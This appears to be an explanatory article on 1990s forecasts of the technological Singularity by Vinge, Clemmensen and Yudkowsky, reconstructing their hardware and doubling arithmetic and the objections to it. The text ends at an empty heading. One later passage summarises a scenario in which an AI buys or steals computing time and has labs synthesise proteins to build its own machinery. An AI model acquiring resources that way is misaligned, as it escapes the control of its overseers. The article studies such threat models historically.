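# Early Singularitarian Predictions That Superintelligence Would Arrive in the 2000s or 2010s

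## What was the Singularity, and who was putting dates on it in the 1990s?

Futurists of the 1990s used "the Singularity" to mean the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the rapid change they expected to follow. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its standard form in 1993 and predicted the event would happen between 2005 and 2030. A few years later, some members of the extropians internet mailing list proposed their own dates. Most of them were transhumanists, people who think humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky published a prediction of 2021 and then argued for 2008. Dan Clemmensen predicted in 1996 that the Singularity would come within ten years.

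Those years have passed. How wrong the predictions were depends partly on what event each predictor meant and partly on what kind of claim each date was.

### What Vinge meant by the word

Vinge's list of his essays, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, traces the idea in his non-fiction to an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In March 1993 he presented the version that was later widely cited, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Vinge (1993) argued that technology was about to produce minds more intelligent than any human, and he compared this change to the appearance of humans on Earth.

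Vinge argued that technical progress should go much faster once minds better than ours are driving it, and that those minds could build still better ones, each in less time than the last. He credited this idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual task, including machine design, and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

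The word "singularity" refers to a breakdown in prediction. Forecasters can extrapolate what people will do, but they have no model of what something much cleverer than themselves would do. Yudkowsky later explained the choice of word in a letter to the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, which he reposted to the extropians list in *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He wrote that the analogy was with the centre of a black hole, where the known laws of physics stop giving sensible answers.

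Human-level AI, meaning a machine that could do whatever a person can do, would not yet be the Singularity in Vinge's sense, though he thought the gap between the two would be short. In a 1995 interview with Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, held in Elon University's collection of early predictions, he called it only a small leap from machines as smart as humans to machines that are smarter. Human-equivalent hardware, meaning a computer with as much raw processing power as a human brain is estimated to have, is an earlier milestone still, because such a computer might have no intelligent software to run. Some of the people who calculated a date for the Singularity were really calculating a date for this hardware. According to Yudkowsky's letter, the best-known projection of this sort combined an estimate of the brain's processing power with Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles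 at a steady interval, and arrived at 2035.

Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the Singularity; fast technical progress alone was not enough. He quoted the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of ever-accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge expected only a glut of technical riches that nobody would properly absorb.

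Few people kept to this usage. Yudkowsky wrote his letter to correct a columnist who had defined the Singularity by the rapid pace of change. He complained that people now gave the name to any graph that went to infinity, including one of world population that did so in 2029. In July 1998, Bryan Moss asked the extropians list what the term meant. He had already collected several answers: runaway population growth, AI speeding up the design of computers, a superintelligence emerging from the internet, or the point beyond which nobody can predict. In *Re: The Singularity*, Clemmensen (1998) defended some part of nearly every answer.

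Clemmensen's own definition was closer to the acceleration view. His essay *Paths to the Singularity* (Clemmensen, April 1996) described technical progress as an exponential curve that inventions such as the printing press and the computer had occasionally made steeper. The Singularity would be a threshold after which further thresholds followed in very quick succession. But he expected the trigger to be an entity modestly more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and he defined intelligence as technical creativity, so in practice he and Vinge were expecting much the same event.

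### Why 2005 to 2030

Vinge listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single intelligent entity. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that one could reasonably call the user superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. Having several routes made Vinge more confident, since any one of them would be enough.

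All of these routes except the biological one depend largely on better computer hardware, the only part of the argument with a measurable trend. Vinge said he based his date largely on the steady improvement in hardware over the previous few decades, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). He thought it was probably foolish to expect a machine with human abilities until hardware matched the brain.

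He thought that writing the software would probably be tricky and involve many false starts, in which case self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. So his date for AI, at least, is a hardware date plus an unspecified delay for software.

The hardware date was very uncertain. Vinge reported on an August 1992 workshop, held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority believed that the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If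 computing speed doubles every two years, closing a gap of a thousand takes about twenty years and closing a gap of ten billion takes about sixty-six, so the two minority views imply dates more than four decades apart.

Vinge considered what would follow if the pessimists were right. In that scenario, hardware progress would begin to flatten in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, and the Singularity might then never come.

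Vinge's window closely matches Moravec's range at both ends. It fits less well with the software delay added, since parity in 2032 would be too late for a thinking machine by 2030. Vinge could answer that he was not relying on AI alone. He thought that "intelligence amplification", his term for making people smarter through networks and interfaces, was very likely much easier than pure AI, because human evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He even suggested that the internet might lead to the Singularity before anything else. These other routes make his window defensible, but they also make the dates less dependent on the hardware trend he said he had based them on.

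In his abstract, Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In the body of the essay, he wrote that they would actually create it in that time. Thirty years from the symposium is March 2023. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years from now" can be repeated indefinitely without its deadline ever arriving, so Vinge gave specific years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

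Vinge's prediction was a twenty-five-year window, from 2005 to 2030, with no year singled out as the most likely. He gave no probability either. He said he would be surprised by a date outside the window, but a person may be surprised by something they gave one chance in five or one in fifty. It is therefore wrong to say he predicted 2005 or 2030, which are only the ends of the window. He also spoke of the great events as twenty years off, which would be 2013, but he was describing his own unease, not making a forecast. Vinge returned to the window in 2010, and it runs through the end of 2030.

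### The extropians and the singularitarians

Vinge was writing for aerospace engineers and science-fiction readers. The people who took up his idea and argued about the year were mostly extropians, members of a transhumanist movement that began in California in the late 1980s. They coined "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) dates the first issue of Max More and Tom Morrow's magazine *Extropy* to 1988 and the founding of their Extropy Institute to 1992, though the Lifeboat Foundation gives 1990 for the Institute. More recalled in the Roots of Progress newsletter that he and another graduate student, neither of whom had any money, had started it.

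The Institute's members wanted to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence, most of them with as little government as possible. Many had signed up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. They also often discussed uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story in the London *Observer* that March, counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people who followed the mailing list. McClellan treated them as a comic Californian cult for much of the article, but added that he had heard scientists in respectable American laboratories discussing the same ideas. The Institute had some contact with such scientists. Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, gave the keynote speech at its second conference, in June 1995.

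The Extropians mailing list mattered most for the predicted dates. It opened in 1991, according to More (1997) in *Extropy Institute information*, and Bostrom judges that it was perhaps more important than the conferences. He names the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney and the neuroscience student Anders Sandberg among its more thoughtful regulars in the mid-1990s. The list was busy for such a small movement. The archive's folder for August 2000, headed *Extropians*, holds 1,633 messages, more than fifty a day. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* announced a searchable edition that covers some 256,000 messages over twenty years. Much of the evidence about who predicted what comes from these messages, in which people wrote quickly, teased one another and seldom defined their terms.

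The singularitarians were a smaller circle that grew out of the list. According to the Alignment Forum, an extropian who called himself Mark Plus coined the word, which at first meant someone who believed that technological progress would cause a singularity in human history. The usage was still unsettled in October 1997, when Clemmensen was calling himself the most radical "singularitan" because of his ten-year prediction. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, cheerfully disputed that claim and added that both of them thought the Singularity could occur at any time.

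Yudkowsky asked Mark Plus for the word "singularitarian" and changed its meaning. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky 2000) defined a singularitarian as someone who thinks the creation of greater-than-human intelligence desirable "and who works to that end", so believing that it would happen was no longer enough. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in July 2000. By September the singularitarians had their own mailing list, where one member had asked for a formal vote on whether to call themselves Singularians instead (Yudkowsky 2000, *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal...*). The change in meaning affects how one should read the dates, because people who are working to bring an event about have reasons to name a year that people who are merely waiting for it do not.

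Yudkowsky began as a teenager. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives his date of birth as 11 September 1979, so he was sixteen for most of 1996. He later co-founded the Institute and became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI.

When he returned to the list after some years away, Clemmensen (2001), in *Re-introducing Dan Clemmensen*, described himself as a systems architect for data communications equipment at a company that was building a very large internet router. His picture of the Singularity reflects this engineering background. He expected it to begin with a programmer, a set of software tools and the computers of the internet, without a breakthrough in understanding the mind.

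### Four kinds of dated statement

These writers dated the Singularity in several different ways, so if a given year passes without it happening, that counts more against some of them than others.

A point projection names a single year in which someone expects the event, often because a calculation produced that year. The hardware graph's 2035 and Yudkowsky's 2021 are both examples. Such projections are easy to check and nearly always wrong to some degree, so the useful questions afterwards are how far off they were and which input caused the error.

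Vinge's range has an earliest and a latest date, but Clemmensen's has only a latest one, since "within ten years" covers a Singularity in 1998 as well as one in 2006. People tend to reduce a range to its last year when they repeat it. By January 2002 a member of the list was writing of the Singularity coming "as predicted in 2006", and Clemmensen (2002), in *Re: We're stuck with each other*, had to restate what he had said.

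A target date is the date by which someone wants or needs an event to happen, which may not be when they expect it. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky called 2010 the target date and added that 2005 would be better. A missed target shows that the plan failed or that nobody carried it out, but it doesn't by itself show that the planner had forecast success. Still, few people set a target they believe is impossible to meet, so a target is some evidence of what its author thought possible.

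A hoped-for scenario is an even weaker claim. It describes, with dates, how things might go if they went well, and its author is committed to little more than the view that this outcome is possible and welcome. Yudkowsky's remark that 2005 would be better leans toward this kind of claim. So does talk of a Singularity that could occur at any time, which rules out no year, although it sounds like a very early forecast.

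| Author | Year made | Date given | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Range |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | 2021 | Point projection |
| Clemmensen | 1996 | Within ten years (by 2006) | Range, upper limit only |
| Yudkowsky | After 1996 | 2008 | Point projection |
| Yudkowsky, *The Plan to Singularity* | By 2000 | 2010, with 2005 preferred | Target date |

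## How did Yudkowsky calculate 2021?

The 2021 date comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity*, which he put online in November 1996, when he was seventeen, and revised until 2001. He started from an estimate of when computers would match the processing power of a human brain, and argued that the Singularity would follow only a few years later because AIs would take over the design of computers and work faster with each new machine.

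Yudkowsky first made the argument about AI designers on the extropians list. Hanson had objected that each gain in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to achieve it. On 16 November 1996 Yudkowsky answered that speed alone would be enough. In his argument, computer power doubles every two years, but once the researchers are themselves computers, it doubles every two years as they experience time, and it goes to infinity four years after they reach human equivalence. He called this "recursive Moore's Law". The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had set out the same argument in 1985.

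Two days later, Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay to the list in *Sites*. He described it as an attempt to emphasize how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. The arithmetic served to introduce that subject.

### The halving series

Suppose that AIs as capable as human computer engineers, and running at human speed, take over the design of computers. Human engineers double computing speed every two years, so the AIs also need two years for their first doubling. They then move onto the faster machines they have designed and think twice as fast. The next doubling still takes two years of work, but the AIs get through that work in one calendar year. The one after takes six months, then three months, then six weeks. The total is

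2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 4 years.

The series has infinitely many terms but adds up to four, because each term is half of what remains. Four years after human equivalence, computing speed would have doubled infinitely many times. Yudkowsky pointed out to Hanson that mathematicians call a point where a quantity goes to infinity a singularity. Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, objected that this was not the technological Singularity, which he took to be a fuzzy picture of a world too different to predict.

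If a doubling takes T years of work at human speed, the limit comes 2T years after human equivalence, so an eighteen-month doubling time gives three years. Most of the growth comes at the very end. If T is two years, the AIs are about a thousand times faster than humans after ten doublings, a day and a half before the limit, and a million times faster after twenty, two minutes before the limit.

The figure of exactly four years assumes that the AIs work at their old speed until each doubling is complete. If they could use each small improvement as soon as they made it, they would reach the limit after about 2.9 years (the initial two-year doubling time divided by the natural logarithm of 2).

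### What was supposed to happen in 2021

Papworth (2005) copied the essay's opening into *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, an October post on her blog about online communities. After the halving series, Yudkowsky told readers to plug in current computing speeds, the current doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, and "the numbers match in: 2021", though he added that he would personally like to do it sooner. He gave none of the three numbers in that passage.

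Read literally, Yudkowsky's sentence makes 2021 the year of human-equivalent hardware, because the numbers that "match" in it are the speeds of a computer and a brain. The Singularity would then follow in about 2025. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* instead takes 2021 to be the year of the Singularity, which would put human equivalence four years earlier, in about 2017.

A letter he wrote ten days after announcing the essay supports the literal reading. Writing to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine, Yudkowsky (1996) estimated in *Nanotechnology* that the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second and computers of the time 10¹², with computing power doubling every eighteen months. He predicted that computing power would go to infinity three years after computers matched human researchers, and that the Singularity would come in "approximately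 2025". He recommended the essay as an expanded version of the argument.

These inputs are enough to reconstruct the calculation, although Yudkowsky did not set them beside the year 2021 in the essay's opening:

- The brain is 10¹⁷ ÷ 10¹² = 100,000 times faster than the computer, which is about 16.6 doublings.
- At eighteen months each, 16.6 doublings take 24.9 years.
- Counting from late November 1996, the computer catches up in the autumn of 2021.
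- Three more years bring the limit to the autumn of 2024, which rounds to 2025.

Yudkowsky most likely meant 2021 as the date for human-equivalent hardware, because that reading fits his figures closely and the alternatives fit worse. To put the Singularity in 2021, he would have needed an estimate of the brain's computing power four to six times lower than the one in his letter. He also can't have combined the letter's other figures with the two-year doubling time from the essay's opening lines, since that would delay human-equivalent hardware until 2030. People who quote 2021 as his date for the Singularity are therefore probably giving a date three or four years earlier than he predicted.

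When 2021 entered the essay is less certain. AI Impacts lists the prediction under 1996 but cites version 1.2.5, which the catalogue entry for Yudkowsky (2001), *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, dates to 27 May 2001. In September 1998 Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, quoted a long passage from an earlier version, whose figures lead to 2039 instead. In that passage, computers reached human equivalence "at around 2035" at the old rate of progress, the AIs then took two years, one year and six months over their first three doublings, and computing power went to infinity six months later. Hanson left gaps in his quotation, so 2021 may have appeared elsewhere in the 1998 essay. The letter shows that by November 1996 Yudkowsky already had the numbers that lead to 2021, but the earliest version known to contain the year itself is from 2001.

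### How far the date moves when the inputs change

The date of human-equivalent hardware is the starting date plus the number of doublings needed times the doubling time. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the brain's speed to the computer's. Because of the logarithm, large errors in the speed estimates move the date by only a moderate number of years. A tenfold change in the brain estimate is 3.3 doublings, which is 6.6 years at a two-year doubling time and 5 years at eighteen months.

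Estimates of the brain's computing power differed by much more than a factor of ten. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec compared the retina's work with that of robot vision programs and concluded that matching it would take 1,000 million instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain, a thousandth of Yudkowsky's figure. Divided among the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons, Moravec's estimate works out to a thousand operations per second for each neuron, compared with a million for Yudkowsky's. The difference is ten doublings of computing power, or fifteen years at Yudkowsky's rate. Yudkowsky later lowered his estimate.

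The doubling time was also uncertain. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1997) reported that it had fallen from two years to eighteen months, and might be as short as twelve months on the latest data. Since Yudkowsky's calculation needs 16.6 doublings, each extra month in the doubling time delays the hardware by about 17 months.

The table below starts from Yudkowsky's 10¹² operations per second in late November 1996. Each cell gives the year of human-equivalent hardware, then the year of the limit. The last row is for a brain a thousand times more powerful than Yudkowsky assumed, which is still less powerful than the most pessimistic participants in Vinge's 1992 workshop feared.

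| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 2003, 2005 | 2006, 2009 | 2010, 2014 |
| 10¹⁷ (Yudkowsky's letter) | 2013, 2015 | 2021, 2024 | 2030, 2034 |
| 10²⁰ | 2023, 2025 | 2036, 2039 | 2050, 2054 |

The hardware dates run from 2003 to 2050, and a reasonable person in 1996 could have defended most of them, so the calculation should have given a range of several decades.

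The starting speed in the table is also an assumption. Yudkowsky used 10¹², roughly the speed of a top supercomputer; Bostrom put the fastest machine of December 1997 at 1.5 × 10¹². At "human equivalence", then, the world might have enough hardware for only one artificial researcher on its best computer, or a handful of them, but the halving series requires AIs that can do the work of the whole computer industry. Leitl estimated that a personal computer or workstation of 1996 could simulate about a hundred neurons in real time. If the brain has 10¹¹ neurons, ordinary desktop machines would need about thirty doublings from his figure to match it, which would happen in 2041.

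### What the argument takes for granted

Even with perfect inputs, the calculation gives a date only for hardware. "Computer power does not equal smartness", Hanson replied the day after Yudkowsky put the argument to him. William Kitchen, who joined the exchange that evening, thought this missed the point, because the scenario begins with machines that already have human-level intelligence and needs only speed after that. Kitchen was right about the halving series, but Yudkowsky got his starting date by comparing computers with brains, which leaves out the software delay that Vinge had allowed for.

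Yudkowsky expected the software to take work of its own. In September 1998 he told the list that, with computing power equal to a brain's and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could have an intelligence with transhuman abilities running within five years. On that schedule, hardware in 2021 would mean AI by 2026. He also thought he could do it in about ten years with a substantial fraction of the existing internet, without waiting for brain-equivalent hardware. By these two estimates, AI could come well before 2021 or some years after, so the hardware date did little to determine when AI would arrive. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", includes a speech he wrote for a roboticist who combines Moore's law with an estimate of the brain's computing power.

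The halving series also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. Hanson asked for an argument for this in 1996, and he had already suggested that the work might get harder. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much research as the last, the AIs, which have meanwhile become twice as fast, finish it in three quarters of the time, and the series sums to eight years instead of four. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, every doubling takes two years forever, and there is no explosion. Yudkowsky's claim that recursive Moore's Law would outrun any task, however its difficulty grew, is therefore false for any task whose difficulty at least doubles at each step.

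The history of computing gave some reason to think that the work gets harder. Kitchen pointed out that the number of computer designers had grown considerably over the previous few decades, and that circuit simulators and automatic wiring programs had automated much of their routine work. The total intelligence applied to the problem had therefore been growing, while the doubling time stayed roughly steady. He expected intelligent machines to continue the same curve, perhaps with a shorter but still constant doubling time.

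Hanson made a similar case in 1998. He argued that over half a century, doubling times had not changed in proportion to the number of people doing hardware research, and that nobody would expect progress to go twice as fast if the industry doubled its researchers next year. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two researchers are not the same as one researcher at double speed. Much research consists of steps that depend on earlier steps, so a second person cannot begin step two until the first finishes step one, whereas a faster mind gets to step two sooner.

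Years later, Yudkowsky gave a reasonable answer to Kitchen's observation about better tools. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined engineers at the chipmaker Intel working with computers from 1998, and doubted that their progress would fall back to the 1998 level. He also doubted that giving them computers from 2018 would make chips double ten times as fast, every 1.8 months. If he was right, better tools had so far sped up chip design only a little, and past progress was close to what researchers working at a constant speed would achieve. But the thought experiment doesn't address Kitchen's other observation, that the number of engineers kept growing.

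Designers also need chip factories built and experiments run, which takes time however fast they think. Suppose that six months of each two-year doubling goes to this work and cannot be shortened. The doublings then take two years, 15 months, about 10 months and so on, approaching six months. The first ten take eight years instead of four. After that, speed doubles twice a year, which is very fast by historical standards, but it never becomes infinite.

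The faster the AIs thought, the longer factory delays would seem to them. A list member who had read Yudkowsky's draft of a form letter, "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough", objected that if everyone thought ten times as fast, progress would be ten times faster by the clock but would seem no faster to them. If factories didn't speed up too, progress would seem slower. A designer running at a thousand times human speed would experience a six-month wait for a factory as five hundred years.

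Finally, the series has infinitely many doublings, which physics surely does not allow. This is the most obvious objection, but it affects the date least. If the doublings stopped after the tenth, the AIs would still be a thousand times faster than people, and they would have reached that speed a day and a half before the four years were up. A physical limit would matter far more if it stopped progress before the AIs existed, because the calculation needs 16.6 doublings from human engineers before the series can begin.

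Leitl thought in 1996 that the trend was already failing, because memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch its data, was hardly rising. He expected one more jump when massively parallel computers became common, then a limit on how finely manufacturers could print circuits, then a wait for nanotechnology. Finney also expected silicon to reach its limit within ten years. Bostrom thought that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, and Yudkowsky's calculation relied on it for twenty-five. Papworth joked about the general problem of extrapolating trends, placing beside Yudkowsky's series a report that the number of Elvis impersonators had risen from 170 to 85,000 and that, at this rate, they would make up a third of the world's population by 2019.

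### How seriously Yudkowsky took it

Yudkowsky conceded much of this at the time. In the letter to the man in *Fortune*, he called the arguments he had just given "actually totally implausible". He thought they were too optimistic because a dish of doubling bacteria does not outweigh the world after four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think.

A few days later, Yudkowsky helped draft a standard letter for recruiting people to the cause, and he put the doubling argument at the top. It was the easiest to understand, and he called it an "attention-catcher". When Damien Sullivan said it was also the easiest to doubt, Yudkowsky replied in capitals that this was memetic engineering, not philosophy. Sullivan answered that the people most worth recruiting were the most likely to think about the argument, and would trust the rest of the letter less if they found it silly.

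In a September 1998 reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky said he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He said it was not plausible as an actual scenario, and that he had no justification for assuming that the eighteen-month doubling time would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as human engineers.

Yudkowsky still called the projection pessimistic, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence beyond speed. He described it as a "least-case argument", one that shows the smallest change a person should expect. That is true only if all its errors make it too pessimistic. But the projection also ignored slow factories and research that gets harder, both of which would delay the Singularity, and he had given no reason to think these effects were smaller. The argument shows that machines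 able to speed up their own designers could make progress much faster than it has been, but it cannot show that the Singularity would come by 2021 or 2025.

### The version of 2013

In 1996, Yudkowsky made an assumption about how much each improvement would help with the next. Yudkowsky (2013) treated this as the main open question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and called it the problem of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI might use its abilities to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and he asked how much each would add to those abilities.

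He explained the idea by comparing it to a nuclear reactor. Physicists use k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium leads to. If k is below one, the reaction dies out. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky described three futures for AI. With k below one, each improvement leads to a smaller one and the process dies out. With k slightly above one, AIs gradually speed up the growth of the world economy. He attributed this view to Hanson but warned that Hanson had not confirmed it. With k well above one, a single AI improves itself very quickly. Yudkowsky argued for this last outcome.

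In 2013 he also offered an answer to the problem of slow chip factories. The AI in his fast scenario begins by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing time on other people's computers, and neither requires a new factory. Once it has used up these gains, it is smart enough to design useful proteins. It emails the designs to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within seventy-two hours, and uses the results to build its own molecular machinery. This version reduces the calendar-time problem but doesn't eliminate it, because software and borrowed computers must take the AI far enough to solve protein design before it needs anything slow.

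Yudkowsky no longer offered a year. He gave the timing of an intelligence explosion as his example of a question that people would like to answer but probably can't.

The main objection to the 2013 version, which Yudkowsky set out himself, is that intelligence may have sharply diminishing returns. Many problems in computer science require searching through a number of possibilities that grows exponentially, so each equal step forward takes many times more computing than the last. An AI that puts w units of work into improving itself might then gain only the logarithm of w. If w is a million, the gain is about 13.8 units. When the AI adds that gain to its original million and tries again, the new gain differs from the old one only in the fifth decimal place. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge similarly suggested that the Singularity might fail to happen because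 the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware it runs on.

Chess gives the objection some support. Yudkowsky noted that exponential growth in computing power produces only a linear rise in a chess program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But a fixed gap in Elo points means a fixed chance of winning, so a program that gains points steadily will eventually beat its older self in almost every game. Whether that is a small return depends on what the extra strength is worth, and chess ratings don't measure that for science or engineering.

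Yudkowsky replied that if better minds required exponentially more effort, evolution should have needed perhaps ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor, to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. In a footnote he called this summary "incredibly oversimplified". The argument is evidence against the view that intelligence always gets exponentially harder to improve, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because natural selection did not use each species' intelligence to design the next, and k is supposed to measure how well that would work.

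## Why did Yudkowsky's date move from 2035 to 2008?

Less than a year after the letter that gave 2025, Yudkowsky was calling 2008 the most probable date for the Singularity. In January 2001, he listed opinions he had changed over the years and wrote that his date had "moved from 2025 to 2008".

The evidence for an earlier date of 2035 is weaker, and Yudkowsky probably never held that forecast himself. It comes from Jim Fehlinger, a programmer on the extropians list, who answered that message the next day. In *What's in store for 2008?*, Fehlinger (2001) recalled that the date was first 2035, then 2025 and now 2008, and he marked the 2035 "IIRC" ("if I recall correctly"). He had discovered Yudkowsky's web pages in 1997, so he may have been remembering the early version of *Staring into the Singularity*, in which computers reached human equivalence "at around 2035". That was a date for hardware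 at the old rate of progress. Yudkowsky's own date for the Singularity was already 2025 in 1996, and when he mentioned 2035 in October 1997 he credited it to Moravec. He neither confirmed nor corrected the 2035 date when he replied to Fehlinger.

Memory was an unreliable guide on this list. One member believed until January 2002 that Yudkowsky had predicted a Singularity in 2006, which was Clemmensen's limit. The dates that Yudkowsky stated himself are these:

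| Statement | Date | What he said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, November 1996 | About 2025 | When the Singularity will occur |
| Yudkowsky, October 1997 | 2008 | Most probable time, with 2025 as the latest |
| Yudkowsky, September 1999 | 2020 | First transhuman AIs at the current rate of progress |
| Yudkowsky, January 2001 | 2008 | His date, in a range that "still goes up to 2020" |
| Yudkowsky, October 2001 | 2005 to 2020 | Nine-tenths of the probability |
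| Yudkowsky, January 2002 | 2005 to 2020 | 2008 to 2015 more likely |

Yudkowsky's September 1999 date of 2020 was his estimate of how long AI researchers would take if he was not running things, so it was not a retreat from his earlier date. He said he would like to have it done by 2005, and *The Plan to Singularity*, which followed the next year, set a target of 2010. The large change therefore came between November 1996 and October 1997. He still gave 2008 as his date in January 2001, though most of the range he gave over the following year was later.

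### Extrapolating the forecasts

Yudkowsky's first argument for 2008 had nothing to do with computers. On 5 October 1997, in a reply to Clemmensen, Yudkowsky presented what he called his "oddest calculating method yet", which was to extrapolate the predictions themselves. Between 1980 and 1995, he wrote, the expected date of the Singularity had moved from 2035 to 2020, so it was coming forward by one year every year. If that continued, the forecast made in year *t* would be

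4015 − *t*.

The forecast date, 4015 − *t*, is 2035 for *t* = 1980 and 2020 for *t* = 1995. It moves one year earlier with each year that passes, so the wait shrinks by two years every year, from 55 years in 1980 to 25 in 1995. The wait reaches zero when 4015 − *t* = *t*, at *t* = 2007.5, which Yudkowsky rounded to 2008. He said he found the argument "strangely compelling, perhaps because it sounds so meta".

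It can be reasonable to correct for a trend in forecasts in advance, because forecasters who keep revising in the same direction are probably repeating a mistake. People who assume steady progress while progress is speeding up, for example, would keep finding that their dates were too late. But the correction works only for someone who knows why the forecasts moved, and Yudkowsky gave no reason. Average forecasts also shift when different people start making them, when people change what they mean by the event, or when optimism becomes fashionable, and none of this brings the event closer. Even if the trend had continued perfectly until 2007, it would have shown only that forecasters that year expected the Singularity immediately, and they could all have been wrong.

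The trend also had only two data points. Hal Finney doubted the first within hours and asked for evidence that anyone in 1980 had predicted 2035. Yudkowsky answered that evening from memory, because he had lent out his books. He said that 2035 came from Moravec's first calculation of when machines would match humans, made in "1980 or thereabouts", though possibly in 1984. He named no source for the second data point, a 1995 forecast of 2020.

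The next day Finney quoted what Moravec had written in *Mind Children* in 1988. Moravec expected a supercomputer costing $10 million to be powerful enough for human-level AI before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 to be powerful enough by 2030. The answer changes a good deal with the choice of first point:

- If Moravec made the 2035 forecast in 1984, the date came forward by 15 years in 11, and the wait reaches zero in 2005.
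- Starting from the personal computer of 2030, forecast in 1988, also gives 2005.
- Starting from the supercomputer of 2010, forecast in 1988, the date moved back by ten years in seven. It is receding faster than time passes, and the Singularity never comes.

Moravec's own forecasts did not move rapidly closer in his later writing either. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Moravec still relied on the growth of computer power "over the next half century" to produce robots that learn like mammals.

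In Finney's experience, however, the Singularity had stayed 20 to 30 years in the future, as AI had since the 1950s. On that pattern, the predicted date recedes by about a year every year and never arrives. Yudkowsky objected that the early AI predictions were "wild optimism" and did not extrapolate from measured rates of progress. As a counterexample, Finney cited G. Harry Stine, who in 1961 extrapolated from the measured speeds at which people had travelled and found that human speed should become infinite in 1982.

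Finney suspected that people predict wonders 20 to 30 years away because that distance is safe. Yudkowsky replied, "2008? How safe is that?" This was a fair answer, since he would probably still be around to be embarrassed if he was wrong, but his willingness to risk embarrassment was not evidence that 2008 was the right date.

### "Any day now"

In the same message to Clemmensen, Yudkowsky wrote that the Singularity "could indeed occur any day now", but he meant this "more in the sense of potential than probability". He thought the Web already had more than enough computing power to wake up, if anyone knew how to program it, and that nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, might be a single breakthrough away. He also thought he could almost certainly write the necessary program on the computer in front of him if he knew how.

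Yudkowsky's example was EURISKO, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. EURISKO searched for useful rules of thumb and could apply the same search to the rules that guided it, so it was an early attempt at a program that improves itself. Yudkowsky wrote that, for all anyone knew at the time, the Singularity could have happened when Lenat first ran it. Nobody had a theory of how far such a program would go, so nobody could have ruled out runaway self-improvement. But no runaway followed when Lenat ran it, which is some evidence that the ability to revise one's own rules is not enough. Anyone who uses EURISKO to show that the Singularity could come at any moment should count that result too.

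Yudkowsky thought several years would pass before "Big Money" went into developing the Singularity. After that, he gave 2:1 odds, or a two-thirds probability, that either the Singularity or "worlddeath" would occur within two years. He did not say how he would divide that probability between the two outcomes. The statement also doesn't give a calendar date, because the two years begin only when somebody spends the money. It does show that he thought the problem needed only a couple of years of well-funded effort, although by his own account he didn't then know how to write the program.

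### A design of his own

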